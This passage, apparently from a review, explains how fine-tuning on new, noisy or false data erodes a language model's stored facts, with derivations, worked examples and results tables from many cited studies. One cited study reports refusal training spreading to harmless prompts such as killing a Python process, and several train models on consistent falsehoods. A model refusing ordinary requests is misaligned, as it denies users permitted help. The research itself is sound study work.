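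### From the trained example to another question

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyze how one training step on a prompt $x_u$ changes the prediction for a different prompt $x_o$. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives the full derivation. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that records how much each logit for prompt $x$ changes when each weight changes slightly. A step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta J(x_u)^\top g$, and the logits for the other prompt then change by about

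$$\Delta u(x_o) \approx -\eta \, J(x_o) J(x_u)^\top g$$

Converting logits to log probabilities gives the decomposition:

$$\Delta \log p(x_o) \approx -\eta \; \mathcal{A}(x_o) \; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u) \; \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the error on the trained example, the gradient $g$ from above. It sets the direction and strength of the push.

$\mathcal{K}$ is the similarity between the two examples, $J(x_o) J(x_u)^\top$. It is a matrix with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry measures how much pushing one token's logit on the trained prompt moves a token's logit on the other prompt. Two prompts are similar in this sense if their logits depend on the same weights in the same way, even if the prompts look different to a reader.

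$\mathcal{A}$ is the state of the affected prediction. It subtracts the probability-weighted average change from each logit's change, since raising every logit equally changes nothing. For the probability of a single answer $y$, this works out to

$$\Delta p_y \approx p_y (1 - p_y) \left( \Delta u_y - \overline{\Delta u}_{\text{rivals}} \right)$$

where the last term is the average change in the rivals' logits, weighted by their probabilities. If an answer's logit falls by 0.1 relative to its rivals, its probability drops by about 0.025 from a start of 0.5, by 0.009 from 0.9, and by 0.001 from 0.99. The margin falls by about 0.1 each time when one rival holds most of the remaining probability. Damage to a very confident fact is therefore easier to detect in the margin than in the probability.

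Ren illustrates the three factors with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network assigned a higher probability to "4" when shown a 9, which looks similar, but its prediction for a 0 hardly changed. The strength of $\mathcal{K}$ varied a lot during training, but after an erratic start, the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable. That stability allows small effects from many steps to build up in the same direction.

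When an answer has several tokens, each trained token contributes its own error, and the effects add up. Ren fine-tuned models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers and tracked the log probability of other answers to 500 of the prompts. Rewordings of the target answer first became more probable and then less. Answers to a different training question became steadily more probable, although they made no sense for the question being asked. Ren suggests this may explain one type of hallucination, in which a model uses a phrase from one context in another. The experiment shows that trained answers can spread to other prompts, but it used conversational answers, so it doesn't measure the loss of stored facts.

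### Measuring similarity in language models

$\mathcal{K}$ is too large to compute exactly for a language model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* while training models to refuse harmful requests. They trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Similarity was high from the start, and stayed fairly stable, between the harmful prompts and harmless ones that only sounded harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Refusals became more likely for both. Even for ordinary prompts, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% for part of the training, although the models still answered them normally.

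Lu and colleagues also relate $\mathcal{K}$ to the similarity of two prompts' internal activations, which is easier to measure. This similarity sets an upper limit on the strength of $\mathcal{K}$ if training leaves the later layers unchanged and the network responds smoothly to small changes. Under these conditions, strong interference can occur only between prompts with similar activations, though similarity doesn't guarantee it.

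The decomposition can also be reduced to one number per pair of examples, the inner product of their loss gradients. To first order, a training step on one example changes the loss on the other by $-\eta$ times this product, so the step lowers that loss when the product is positive and raises it when the product is negative. To test whether this number tracks forgetting, *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) ranked the questions with negative gradient similarity by its magnitude and compared the top and bottom thirds. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters forgot 137 questions in the most negative third and 4 in the least negative. The contrast was weaker on medical questions, at 113 against 37, so the model forgot some questions even when the similarity was only slightly negative.

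### Facts as keys and answers

Kaplan and colleagues use a simple model of memory in which the similarity between two facts becomes a single number. They follow *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) in treating factual recall as an associative memory, a store that returns an answer when given a key. The key $k_x$ is the model's internal representation of the subject $x$, and each possible answer $y$ has an output direction $a_y$. The store is a matrix that adds up one product for every known fact, and the logit of an answer comes from multiplying the store by the subject's key:

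$$W = \sum_x a_{f(x)} k_x^\top, \qquad u_y(x) = a_y^\top W k_x$$

When the model looks up a fact about Milan, every stored fact contributes its answer, scaled by the overlap between its key and Milan's. If all the key vectors were at right angles, only Milan's answer would come back. A model that stores more facts than its keys have dimensions cannot arrange the keys that way, so other facts add some noise. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) estimates that in a linear memory, the ratio of noise to signal grows in proportion to the number of stored pairs divided by the dimension of the keys.

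Fine-tuning writes to the same store. For a new fact with subject $x_j$ and answer $y_j$, one gradient step adds

$$\Delta W = \eta \left( a_{y_j} - \bar{a}_j \right) k_{x_j}^\top$$

where $\bar{a}_j$ is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them for $x_j$. This is a rank-one update, the product of one column and one row. Its effect on the logits of a held-out subject $x_h$ splits into two factors:

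$$\Delta u_y(x_h) = \eta \; \underbrace{\langle a_y, \, a_{y_j} - \bar{a}_j \rangle}_{\text{answer term}} \; \cdot \; \underbrace{\langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h} \rangle}_{\text{key overlap } \rho_{jh}}$$

The answer term depends only on the new example. It determines which answers gain or lose and by how much, while the key overlap determines how much of that push reaches the held-out fact. If the answer directions are orthonormal (of length 1 and at right angles), the answer term equals the push from the cross-entropy gradient, which is 1 minus the predicted probability for the target and the negative of the predicted probability for each other answer. In that case, $\mathcal{K}$ is the key overlap applied equally to every answer.

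### One training step and its effect on Milan

Suppose a model, asked which country Milan is in, gives logits of 3 for Italy, 1 for Greece and 1 for France. A training example says that some new place is in Greece, but the model had predicted Italy with probability 0.6, Greece with 0.1 and France with 0.3. With a step size of 1 and orthonormal answer directions, the push is −0.6 for Italy, +0.9 for Greece and −0.3 for France. Milan's logits change by this push multiplied by the overlap between Milan's key and the new place's key.

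| For Milan | Before | After, overlap 0.1 | After, overlap 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of Italy | 3 | 2.94 | 2.58 |
| Logit of Greece | 1 | 1.09 | 1.63 |
| Logit of France | 1 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Probability of Italy | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Probability of Greece | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Margin of Italy over Greece | 2.00 | 1.85 | 0.95 |

The greedy answer is still Italy in both cases, but at an overlap of 0.7, training on an example that never mentioned Milan reduced the margin for Milan by more than half.

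In this example, the first-order approximation is less accurate at the larger overlap. It predicts that Italy's probability will fall to 0.69, but the exact softmax gives 0.64. At an overlap of 0.1, the two values agree to two decimal places.

Further steps on the same example do more damage, although each step has a smaller effect because the model is learning the new answer. As long as the keys stay fixed and have length 1, Milan's logits move 0.7 times as much as the new place's logits. For the new place, Greece starts 1.8 behind Italy, so training until Greece leads by 2 requires a total shift of 3.8. This moves Milan's logits about 2.7 toward Greece, which exceeds Italy's lead of 2 for Milan, so the model would place Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, Milan's logits would move only about 0.4.

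This also explains why contradicting a confident prediction can do more harm than the first gradient suggests. Each gradient has a length of at most 1.41, but a more confident prediction takes more steps to reverse. If the model had favored Italy for the new place by 7 instead of 1.8, the total shift would be 9, and the shift for Milan would be 6.3 at the larger overlap.

Overlap in a real model is harder to interpret. In a Qwen model before fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.71 between real cities and invented city-like names, and 0.45 between real cities and random identifiers. Even the lower figure is above the 0.1 in the example. But cosine similarity at one layer may not equal the overlap that matters for recall, and the theory relies only on how overlaps rank. In experiments with these invented names, which a later section covers, forgetting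 was greater at higher overlap.

### Errors that agree and errors that disagree

Fine-tuning uses thousands of examples, and each one shifts the model's prediction for a held-out fact. These shifts can add up or partly cancel. Suppose the model now chooses among five countries, and for Milan it gives Italy a logit of 3 and each of the other four a logit of 1. Eight new places each have an overlap of 0.7 with Milan. For each of these places, the model gives Italy a probability of 0.6 and every other country 0.1. The table shows how one training step on all eight together, with a step size of 0.1 per example, affects the prediction for Milan.

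| Targets of the eight examples | Probability of Italy | Margin of Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 2.00 |
| Greece for all eight | 0.54 | 1.16 |
| Each of the four other countries twice | 0.55 | 1.58 |

When the targets disagree, an example that raises Greece also lowers the other three rivals, so much of the upward push cancels. The downward push on Italy doesn't cancel, because the model predicted Italy for all eight places. The probability of Italy therefore falls by almost the same amount whether or not the targets agree, but the margin falls twice as far when they do. An experimenter who recorded only the answer probability would miss most of this difference.

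The pushes on Milan cancel completely only if the predictions vary as well as the targets. They would add up to zero if every country were the target exactly as often as the model predicted it, and all overlaps were equal.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, derive a similar result for the internal state of a small two-layer memory network. They assume that all keys share a common part, whose strength is $\alpha$, and that the remaining parts are nearly at right angles. To leading order, the hidden state $h$ of every old fact then changes at the rate

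$$\dot{h} = -\alpha \, \bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal across the new facts. If the individual errors point in unrelated directions, the average is small and so is the effect on old facts. If they agree, all old facts move the same way, a shared shift that can hide facts without erasing them, as a later section explains. The errors can agree even when the targets differ. In the network of Palit and colleagues, it was enough for all new answers to come from the same half of the vocabulary. Drawing them from the whole vocabulary largely removed the shared push.

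Correct examples can also hold back an isolated label error early in training, but the network still memorizes the error if training continues. Ren trained a small network on artificial data with three classes and followed examples whose label conflicted with those of similar examples. The prediction for such an example first moved toward the class of the similar examples, because their errors all pushed it that way and together outweighed its own. As the network learned the similar examples, their errors shrank, and the prediction turned toward the wrong label.

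### An approximate rule for forgetting

Even if the average push is small, unequal overlaps leave some random variation. Kaplan and colleagues estimate its size and compare it with the margin $m_h$ that the held-out fact had before fine-tuning:

$$\Pr[\text{forget } x_h] \approx \phi\left( \frac{m_h}{\eta \sqrt{S_h / d}} \right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \rho_{jh}^2$$

$S_h$ is the accumulated overlap between the held-out fact and all the new facts, $d$ is the dimension of the keys, and $\phi$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting therefore becomes more likely as the accumulated overlap or the learning rate rises, and less likely as the margin rises. Doubling the learning rate, halving the margin, and quadrupling the number of equally overlapping examples each have the same effect. Because the overlaps are squared, one example with an overlap of 0.7 counts as much as 49 examples with an overlap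 of 0.1.

The rule rests on several idealizations:

- The keys stay fixed during training, although measurements by Kaplan and colleagues show that they move.
- The effects of separate training steps simply add up, as if no step changed the errors in later ones.
- Every new fact has a different answer, and none of them is the answer to the held-out fact. The synthetic experiments break this condition, because many invented places share a country.
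- Before training, the model doesn't concentrate much probability on any one answer across the new subjects.
- The answer directions are random, with no direction favored.
- The combined random variation follows a bell curve, and the average push is small enough to ignore.

The derivation also assumes that the model keeps its facts in one store, while real models spread them over many layers. Kaplan and colleagues extend the derivation to several stores and find that more overlap still means more forgetting. They use the rule only to predict which facts the model is more likely to forget, not how many it will forget.

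The condition on distinct answers matters most for consistent falsehoods. If thousands of examples repeat one answer and their keys overlap with the held-out fact in the same direction, the average push toward that answer grows with the number of examples. The short version of the rule omits this push, so it probably understates the damage. A fuller version subtracts the push from the margin.

### How far one-step reasoning reaches

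A formula that is accurate for one small step can still fail over a whole training run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested this with LoRA on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tracked the margins of 64 facts per run, nudged the weights along directions to which the margins were sensitive, and used the results to predict the effect of new nudges. At the lowest learning rate they tested, predicted and actual changes in the margin correlated at 0.974 to 0.998. Nudges in random directions changed the margins by less than the numerical noise, which suggests the direction of a weight change matters far more than its size.

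Despite this accuracy, all five forgetting predictions Su and Zhang registered in advance failed on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one for which they had checked the approximation. The response stayed proportional to the size of the nudge for all 40 steps with plain gradient descent, but only for about ten steps with Adam, a common optimizer for language models that rescales the update to each weight. The decomposition also assumes that the weight change is a fixed multiple of the gradient, which is not true under Adam's rescaling.

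The local measurements still helped identify safe facts. Before the test runs, Su and Zhang measured how much each fact's sensitivity to nudges changed over one reference run, and compared this with how far its margin stayed above zero. Facts whose sensitivity changed by less than that distance were never forgotten in 44,976 combinations of a fact and a test run. Only 31% of the facts that had survived the reference run met this condition, and most of the others also survived the test runs. The tests used plain gradient descent for 40 or 80 steps, far fewer than in a typical fine-tuning run.

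## What randomly wrong answers do

When a model can't distinguish wrong targets from correct ones, it can reduce its loss by lowering its confidence in every answer. If training continues, it may instead memorise the wrong targets one by one. Both can hurt its performance on facts outside the training data, but their observable effects differ.

### The probabilities that minimise the loss

Suppose a share $e$ of the targets is wrong, and each error is equally likely to be any of the $K-1$ wrong answers. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of $p_c$ and each wrong answer $j$ a probability of $p_j$, its expected cross-entropy loss is

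$$-(1-e)\log p_c \;-\; \frac{e}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq c}\log p_j$$

This equals the entropy of the targets plus the KL divergence from the targets to the model's probabilities. As in the earlier example with Paris and Lyon, it is lowest when the two distributions match, which happens when $p_c = 1-e$ and each wrong answer has probability $e/(K-1)$.

The table applies this to 40% noise and four possible answers, and compares it with errors that all name the same wrong answer.

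| At the lowest loss | Errors spread over three answers | Errors all on one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Margin | 1.50 | 0.41 |
| Entropy, in nats | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| Correct samples at temperature 0.5 | 87% | 69% |
| Noise rate at which the greedy answer changes | 75% | 50% |

The greedy answer is still correct in both columns, so accuracy can stay the same while confidence falls. If the errors are spread evenly, the greedy answer changes only when $e$ exceeds $(K-1)/K$, which is close to 100% for open-ended questions. With 1,001 possible answers and 40% noise, each wrong answer gets a probability of only 0.0004 and the margin is 7.3, but sampling at a temperature of 1 still gives a wrong answer 40% of the time.

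The noise rate here is the share of targets that are wrong. If a researcher replaces 40% of the targets with random draws from all four options, a quarter of the replacements will be correct by chance, so the noise rate will be 30%.

### Tests with two and four options

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in *REALM* that can be used to check this calculation. They fine-tuned Flan-T5 models on multiple-choice questions labelled by three simulated annotators, whose accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%. If each annotator labelled a third of the questions, the three mixtures of annotators produced about 37%, 50% and 63% wrong labels. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model (780 million parameters) on new questions from two benchmarks.

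| Wrong labels | Lowest-loss probabilities, four options | Accuracy on OpenBookQA (four options) | Lowest-loss probabilities, two options | Accuracy on PIQA (two options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for the correct answer | 71.6% | 1 for the correct answer | 77.8% |
| 37% | 0.63 correct, 0.12 each wrong | 68.8% | 0.63 correct, 0.37 wrong | 75.1% |
| 50% | 0.50 correct, 0.17 each wrong | 65.7% | 0.50 each | 52.0% |
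| 63% | 0.37 correct, 0.21 each wrong | 61.4% | 0.37 correct, 0.63 wrong | 26.3% |

With two options and 63% wrong labels, a model that fitted the labels as well as possible would prefer the option it believed to be wrong, and its accuracy would drop from 77.8% to 22.2%. The measured accuracy was close, at 26.3%. With four options, the correct answer is still the most probable at the same noise rate, and accuracy fell by only 10 points. The model had not trained on the test questions, so it had learned something general about how labels relate to answers. A smaller 250-million-parameter model followed the pattern less closely and scored 46.3% on PIQA at the highest noise rate.

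The calculation assumes that the model can learn any pattern in the errors. In other runs, Ghiasvand and colleagues made the option after the correct answer four times as likely to be the label as each of the other wrong options. On a four-option question with 63% wrong labels, that option was the label about 42% of the time and the correct answer only 37%. A model that fit these labels perfectly would therefore give mostly wrong answers, but accuracy on OpenBookQA only fell to 57.8%. To fit them, the model would have had to find the right answer and then choose the next option, which it apparently didn't learn to do in 200 training steps.

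### When the loss of confidence spreads to other facts

Most fine-tuning questions appear once, with a single target. For the calculation to apply to them, the model has to treat the noise as a feature of the whole dataset. Suppose it gives the correct answer to a known fact a probability of $c$ before fine-tuning, and then learns that a share $e$ of the targets in this format is wrong. Its best prediction of the target gives the correct answer a probability of

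$$p' = (1-e)\,c + \frac{e\,(1-c)}{K-1}$$

With 40% noise and four options, confidence in a fact falls from 0.99 to 0.60, or from 0.95 to 0.58. The facts with the highest initial confidence lose the most, and the model's confidence no longer separates near-certain answers well from fairly certain ones. The same reasoning applies to a held-out fact if its question resembles the training questions and contains no sign that the noise is absent.

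Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found a shift of this kind without using any wrong answers. Jo fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B, a small model, on opinion-poll questions, using the share of people who chose each option as the target. For one question about education spending, the shares were 53.8%, 34.0%, 8.2% and 3.9%. The model learned to spread its probability in a similar way on new poll questions. But on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, its entropy rose and its accuracy fell on almost all of the 15 topics Jo shows.

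The answer format seems to matter. Jo saw no clear change in the model's free-form answers after training on the polls, and suggests that training on option letters confused the model about option letters elsewhere. Jo also trained the model on open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*, whose targets were also spread over several answers. This time, entropy on MMLU fell and accuracy rose. So conflicting targets don't always make a model less confident on other tasks. The experiment used one small model, and Jo did not test why the two datasets had opposite effects.

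### When the model memorises individual errors

Suppose a model is fine-tuned on 1,000 questions it could already answer, each with four possible answers, and 400 of the questions have a random wrong answer as their target. If the model can't identify the errors, it might give every correct answer a probability of 0.60, and its greedy answers would all be right. If it memorises every target, it would give the correct answer a probability near 1 for 600 questions and near 0 for the other 400, so its accuracy on these questions would be 60%. The average probability of the correct answer is about 0.60 in both cases.

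A model that hasn't memorised individual errors can't keep its average training loss below the entropy of the targets, which is 1.11 nats here. A lower loss on the training questions is a sign that the model has begun to memorise those errors.

Once that happens, the calculation no longer gives the probability of an untrained fact, and the damage depends on the interference described in the previous section. When Ghiasvand and colleagues trained a model for five times as long with 63% wrong labels, its accuracy on one science benchmark, ARC, fell from 42.3% to 40.1%.

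Networks usually memorise errors late in training, so stopping early can help. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews a 2022 study by Tänzer and colleagues that divides the fine-tuning of BERT, an early language model, into three phases: fitting the data, settling, and memorising the noise. It also cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, who found LoRA and similar methods more robust than full fine-tuning with 20% to 60% noise, because a small update limits how much a model can memorise. But in the 2026 paper's own test on GPT-2, with 40% of labels wrong, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning (73.9% versus 75.5%).

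Models don't always match the frequencies in their training data, even when the data includes a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a random error. A model that matched the frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the total probability it assigned to the solutions being compared. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution.

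Krestnikov's result also depends on which wrong solutions are counted. When compared only with the one wrong solution in the training data, the correct solution had 77.6% of the probability. This figure is larger partly because it leaves out wrong solutions that the model never saw but still gives some probability. These models had no earlier knowledge to lose, so the experiment tests how models fit contradictory data, not how fine-tuning changes a known fact.

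### Wrong answers, typing errors and grammar errors

The 2026 noise study compared kinds of noise directly, using GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The researchers fine-tuned each model to classify reviews as positive or negative, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples and tested every model on 1,000 clean examples. The scores below are accuracy for reviews, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) for questions, and similarity to a reference translation (BLEU) for translation.

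| Task and model | Clean | 20% wrong targets | 30% wrong targets | 40% wrong targets | 40% typing errors | 40% grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
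| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

At 40% noise, wrong targets did more harm than typing or grammar errors in all nine rows. Typing and grammar errors changed most scores by less than three points and sometimes raised them. Wrong targets lowered scores by amounts ranging from under two points for Llama-2 on translation to 37 for Qwen2 on reviews.

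The review task has only two possible labels, so the calculation predicts that accuracy will hold until half the reviews are mislabelled. The scores at 20% noise roughly fit that prediction, but the drops at 40% are larger than predicted. One reason may be that not all the errors were random. The GPT-2 score of 75.5 matches a run in which the researchers flipped the labels of examples selected for their influence on training. When they selected examples at random, the score was 82.3. The models also went through the reviews three times, so they may have memorised some of the errors.

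Results also vary widely between runs by chance, which may explain why Llama-2 did worse on questions at 30% noise than at 40%. The researchers did not repeat those runs, but they repeated the Llama-2 review run at 40% noise with three other random seeds. Accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, compared with 94.0% to 94.5% after clean training.

The researchers also compared the internal activity of the clean and noisy models. Attention patterns, which determine how the model combines information from different tokens, changed little. Early layers stayed similar, and the largest differences were mostly in later layers, which carry more of the information needed for the task. The researchers measured similarity with CKA, a score that equals 1 when two models represent the differences between examples in the same way. Two clean models with different seeds scored at least 0.89, while the scores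 they cite for comparisons with noisy models were between 0.11 and 0.42.

The model's internal representations changed even for examples whose answers stayed the same. For Qwen2 on reviews at 40% noise, representation similarity (CKA) at the last layer was 0.61 for examples with unchanged answers and 0.26 for those with changed ones. This is consistent with noise affecting a model before its answers change, although CKA doesn't measure whether the correct answer lost probability.

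The reading, review and translation prompts all supply what the model needs, so none of the three tasks tests facts stored in its weights.

### Larger losses on knowledge questions

Benchmarks that supply no passage come closer to testing stored knowledge. In *RobustFT*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B with LoRA on parts of such benchmarks after corrupting 30%, 50% or 70% of the training examples. The model scored 65.3% on MMLU before fine-tuning and 59.5%, 47.5% and 37.3%, respectively, after it. On ARC, the score fell from 82.7% to 70.7%, 61.7% and 47.5%. Scores fell most in knowledge-heavy subjects such as history, healthcare and law.

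If there are four options and the errors are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the correct answer should remain the most probable until 75% of the targets are wrong. Near that limit, small disturbances can change an answer. At 70% noise, the probabilities that minimise the loss are 0.30 for the correct answer and 0.23 for each rival, a difference of only 0.25 in log-probability. The large drop at 50% noise is harder to explain this way, since the difference would be 1.1. Memorisation during the two passes through the data may have contributed. The comparison also lacks a clean control run.

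*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme result on OpenBookQA. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters answered 82.2% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 95.0% after one pass through clean data. After one pass through noisy data, it scored 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A 7-billion-parameter version fell to 27.2%.

Li and colleagues describe the added noise only as small, which makes the collapse difficult to interpret. Evenly spread errors shouldn't cause it at error rates below 75%, and the much smaller Flan-T5 model still scored 61.4% on the same benchmark with 63% wrong labels. The correct answers were also still recoverable, since the 14-billion-parameter model scored 91.6% when trained on the same noisy data with a loss function that gives less weight to improbable targets. The collapse could have come from unstable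 training or from a pattern in the errors that the model learned, but we can't tell without the noise rate and the answer probabilities.

### Wrong reasoning that still improves accuracy

Training on wrong answers can also make a model more accurate. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 worked solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B. They fine-tuned separate models on the 22,222 solutions with a correct final answer and the 25,778 with an incorrect one. On mathematics benchmarks, the models trained only on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and improved 94.7% as much over the original models.

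One model with 4 billion parameters solved about 13% of the training problems before fine-tuning. It solved 34.6% after training on incorrect solutions to those same problems and 36.4% after training on correct ones, so it had not simply memorised the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned to work through problems step by step, using knowledge they already had.

This is consistent with the harm from random label errors, because the two kinds of example differ in how much of the target is wrong. When the target is a single word, a wrong answer makes the whole target wrong. A long solution with a mistake near the end can still contain hundreds of useful tokens, all of which contribute to the loss. If 20 tokens in a 1,000-token solution are wrong, only 2% of the training signal is wrong, although a person checking final answers would reject the example. The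 mistakes also came from a model's attempts to solve the problem, so they weren't random.

Adding incorrect solutions helped most when correct ones were scarce. With 512 correct solutions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 20.4% on five benchmarks. Adding five times as many incorrect solutions raised the average to 26.4%. But the larger dataset also meant more training steps, which may explain part of the gain. The models could reason before answering, and the tests didn't measure how the probability of a directly recalled fact changed.

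### The missing test on known facts

No published experiment seems to have varied the rate of random errors and measured answer probability on held-out known facts. Luo and colleagues varied the noise rate but did not separately test facts the model already knew. Kaplan and colleagues tested held-out known facts, but they added unfamiliar true facts to the training data, not wrong answers. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* tracked token probabilities but did not vary the noise rate. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) covers GPT-4o models trained on different shares of incorrect data, but the errors were deliberately subtle or obvious rather than random, and it measured accuracy and harmful behavior.

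Such an experiment could distinguish between the two explanations for lost confidence. If the model has learned that targets in a certain format are unreliable, its confidence in held-out facts should drift toward $1-e$ in that format and fall much less in others. If memorising errors has disturbed the stored facts, the drop in confidence should persist across formats, grow as the training loss falls below the entropy of the targets, and be greatest for facts that resemble the corrupted examples.

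## What consistent falsehoods do

Random label errors spread the probability lost by the correct answer over many wrong answers, while a consistent falsehood shifts it all to one. Models trained from scratch don't seem to favor the truth over a consistent falsehood. The largest model in Krestnikov's main experiment gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability against random errors, but models of every size gave them only 43.5% to 48.8% against errors that followed one false rule.

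Unlike those models, a model that already knows a fact has an advantage. Fine-tuning on a falsehood may still replace the old answer and may change related answers. It may also teach the model to give a false answer in one setting but still give the old answer in others.

### How one wrong answer takes over

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on texts about 52 facts. Some texts gave the correct answer and the others gave one fixed wrong answer, such as "Marseille" for the capital of France. This training uses the same next-token loss as fine-tuning, but applies it to whole texts.

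| Share of false texts | Responses that gave the false answer | Margin if the model matched the frequencies | Measured margin in the last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +2.2 | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | Over 55% | −2.2 | −4.5 |
| 100% | Over 55%, up to 64% | No finite value | −7.3 |

The measured margin is the logit of the correct answer's first token minus that of the false answer's, averaged over the questions. The frequencies predict the direction of the change but not its size. With equal numbers of true and false texts, the two answers should have tied, but the false one led by 1.5. (The paper's abstract gives a rate above 55% for all shares from 50% up, which doesn't match these detailed results.)

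The models became wrong more often without becoming more undecided, which is the confident error described earlier. The share of responses that matched neither answer stayed at roughly 25% to 35% regardless of how many of the texts were false.

Churina and colleagues also found that preferences often held steady for a long time and then flipped abruptly. They suggest that a falsehood has little visible effect until the model has seen it often enough. But a steady fall in the margin could produce the same pattern, because a count of right and wrong answers changes only when the margin crosses zero.

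Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show how far a true answer's margin over a false one can fall before the model prefers the false one. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on false claims about capital cities, in three runs covering 11 countries each. In 15 of the 33 cases, the model still preferred the true capital, but the average margin had fallen from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. In the other 18 cases, it fell from 16.4 to −0.30. An accuracy test would count the first 15 facts as intact and the other 18 as lost, although the two groups' final margins differed on average by less than half a nat per token.

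### How much of the accuracy loss comes from the false claims

These margins belong to facts that the training data directly contradicted. To look for wider damage, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on a false claim about a capital city or about the spleen, and tested it on 14,042 MMLU questions. Matched control runs used true statements instead. If $A_0$, $A_C$ and $A_P$ are the accuracies of the base model, the truthful control and the model trained on the falsehood, then

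$$A_P - A_0 = (A_C - A_0) + (A_P - A_C)$$

The first term on the right is the loss that truthful training also causes, and the second is the loss due to the false content.

| Subject of the false claim | Total change from the base model | Change shared with truthful training | Change due to the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capital city | −4.39 points | −4.08 points | −0.31 points |
| The spleen | −8.01 points | −7.79 points | −0.21 points |

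Truthful training therefore accounts for 93% of the loss in the capital runs and 97% in the spleen runs. The 95% interval for the effect of the false capital is −0.86 to +0.24 points, so the data are consistent with either a small loss or none.

Results differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Compared with the base model, accuracy in college medicine fell by 9.2 points after the false spleen training but only 0.6 after the false capital training. On a set of questions about global facts, it fell by 2.0 points after the spleen training and 12.0 after the capital training. The damage therefore seems to be greatest in subjects close to the training data. But these losses are relative to the base model, not to each model's truthful control, so training on true statements about the spleen might have lowered medical accuracy just as much.

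Churina and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell severely in models whose training included false texts, but only slightly in clean runs of the same length. However, their training data contained only texts about a few dozen facts, and some models later fell into repetitive loops when asked to justify their answers. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved sharply on a logic test, which the false facts don't obviously explain. Heavy training on contradictions can evidently do wide damage, but these results are weak evidence about the effect of a few false claims in a mixed dataset.

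Neither study measured the probabilities that models assigned to answers about held-out known facts, so confidence could have fallen by more than the 0.31-point difference in MMLU accuracy.

### True and false statements inside the model

In a separate experiment, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* looks for a more general effect on a model's internal activity. It fine-tunes Llama 3 models with LoRA on documents written as if a false claim were true, then uses a probe to score 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China", from 0 for false to 1 for true. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Its gaps are the published ones, which can differ by 0.01 from gaps calculated from the rounded scores.

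| Training data | Examples | Average score, true statements | Average score, false statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 40,000 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False discovery of a dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
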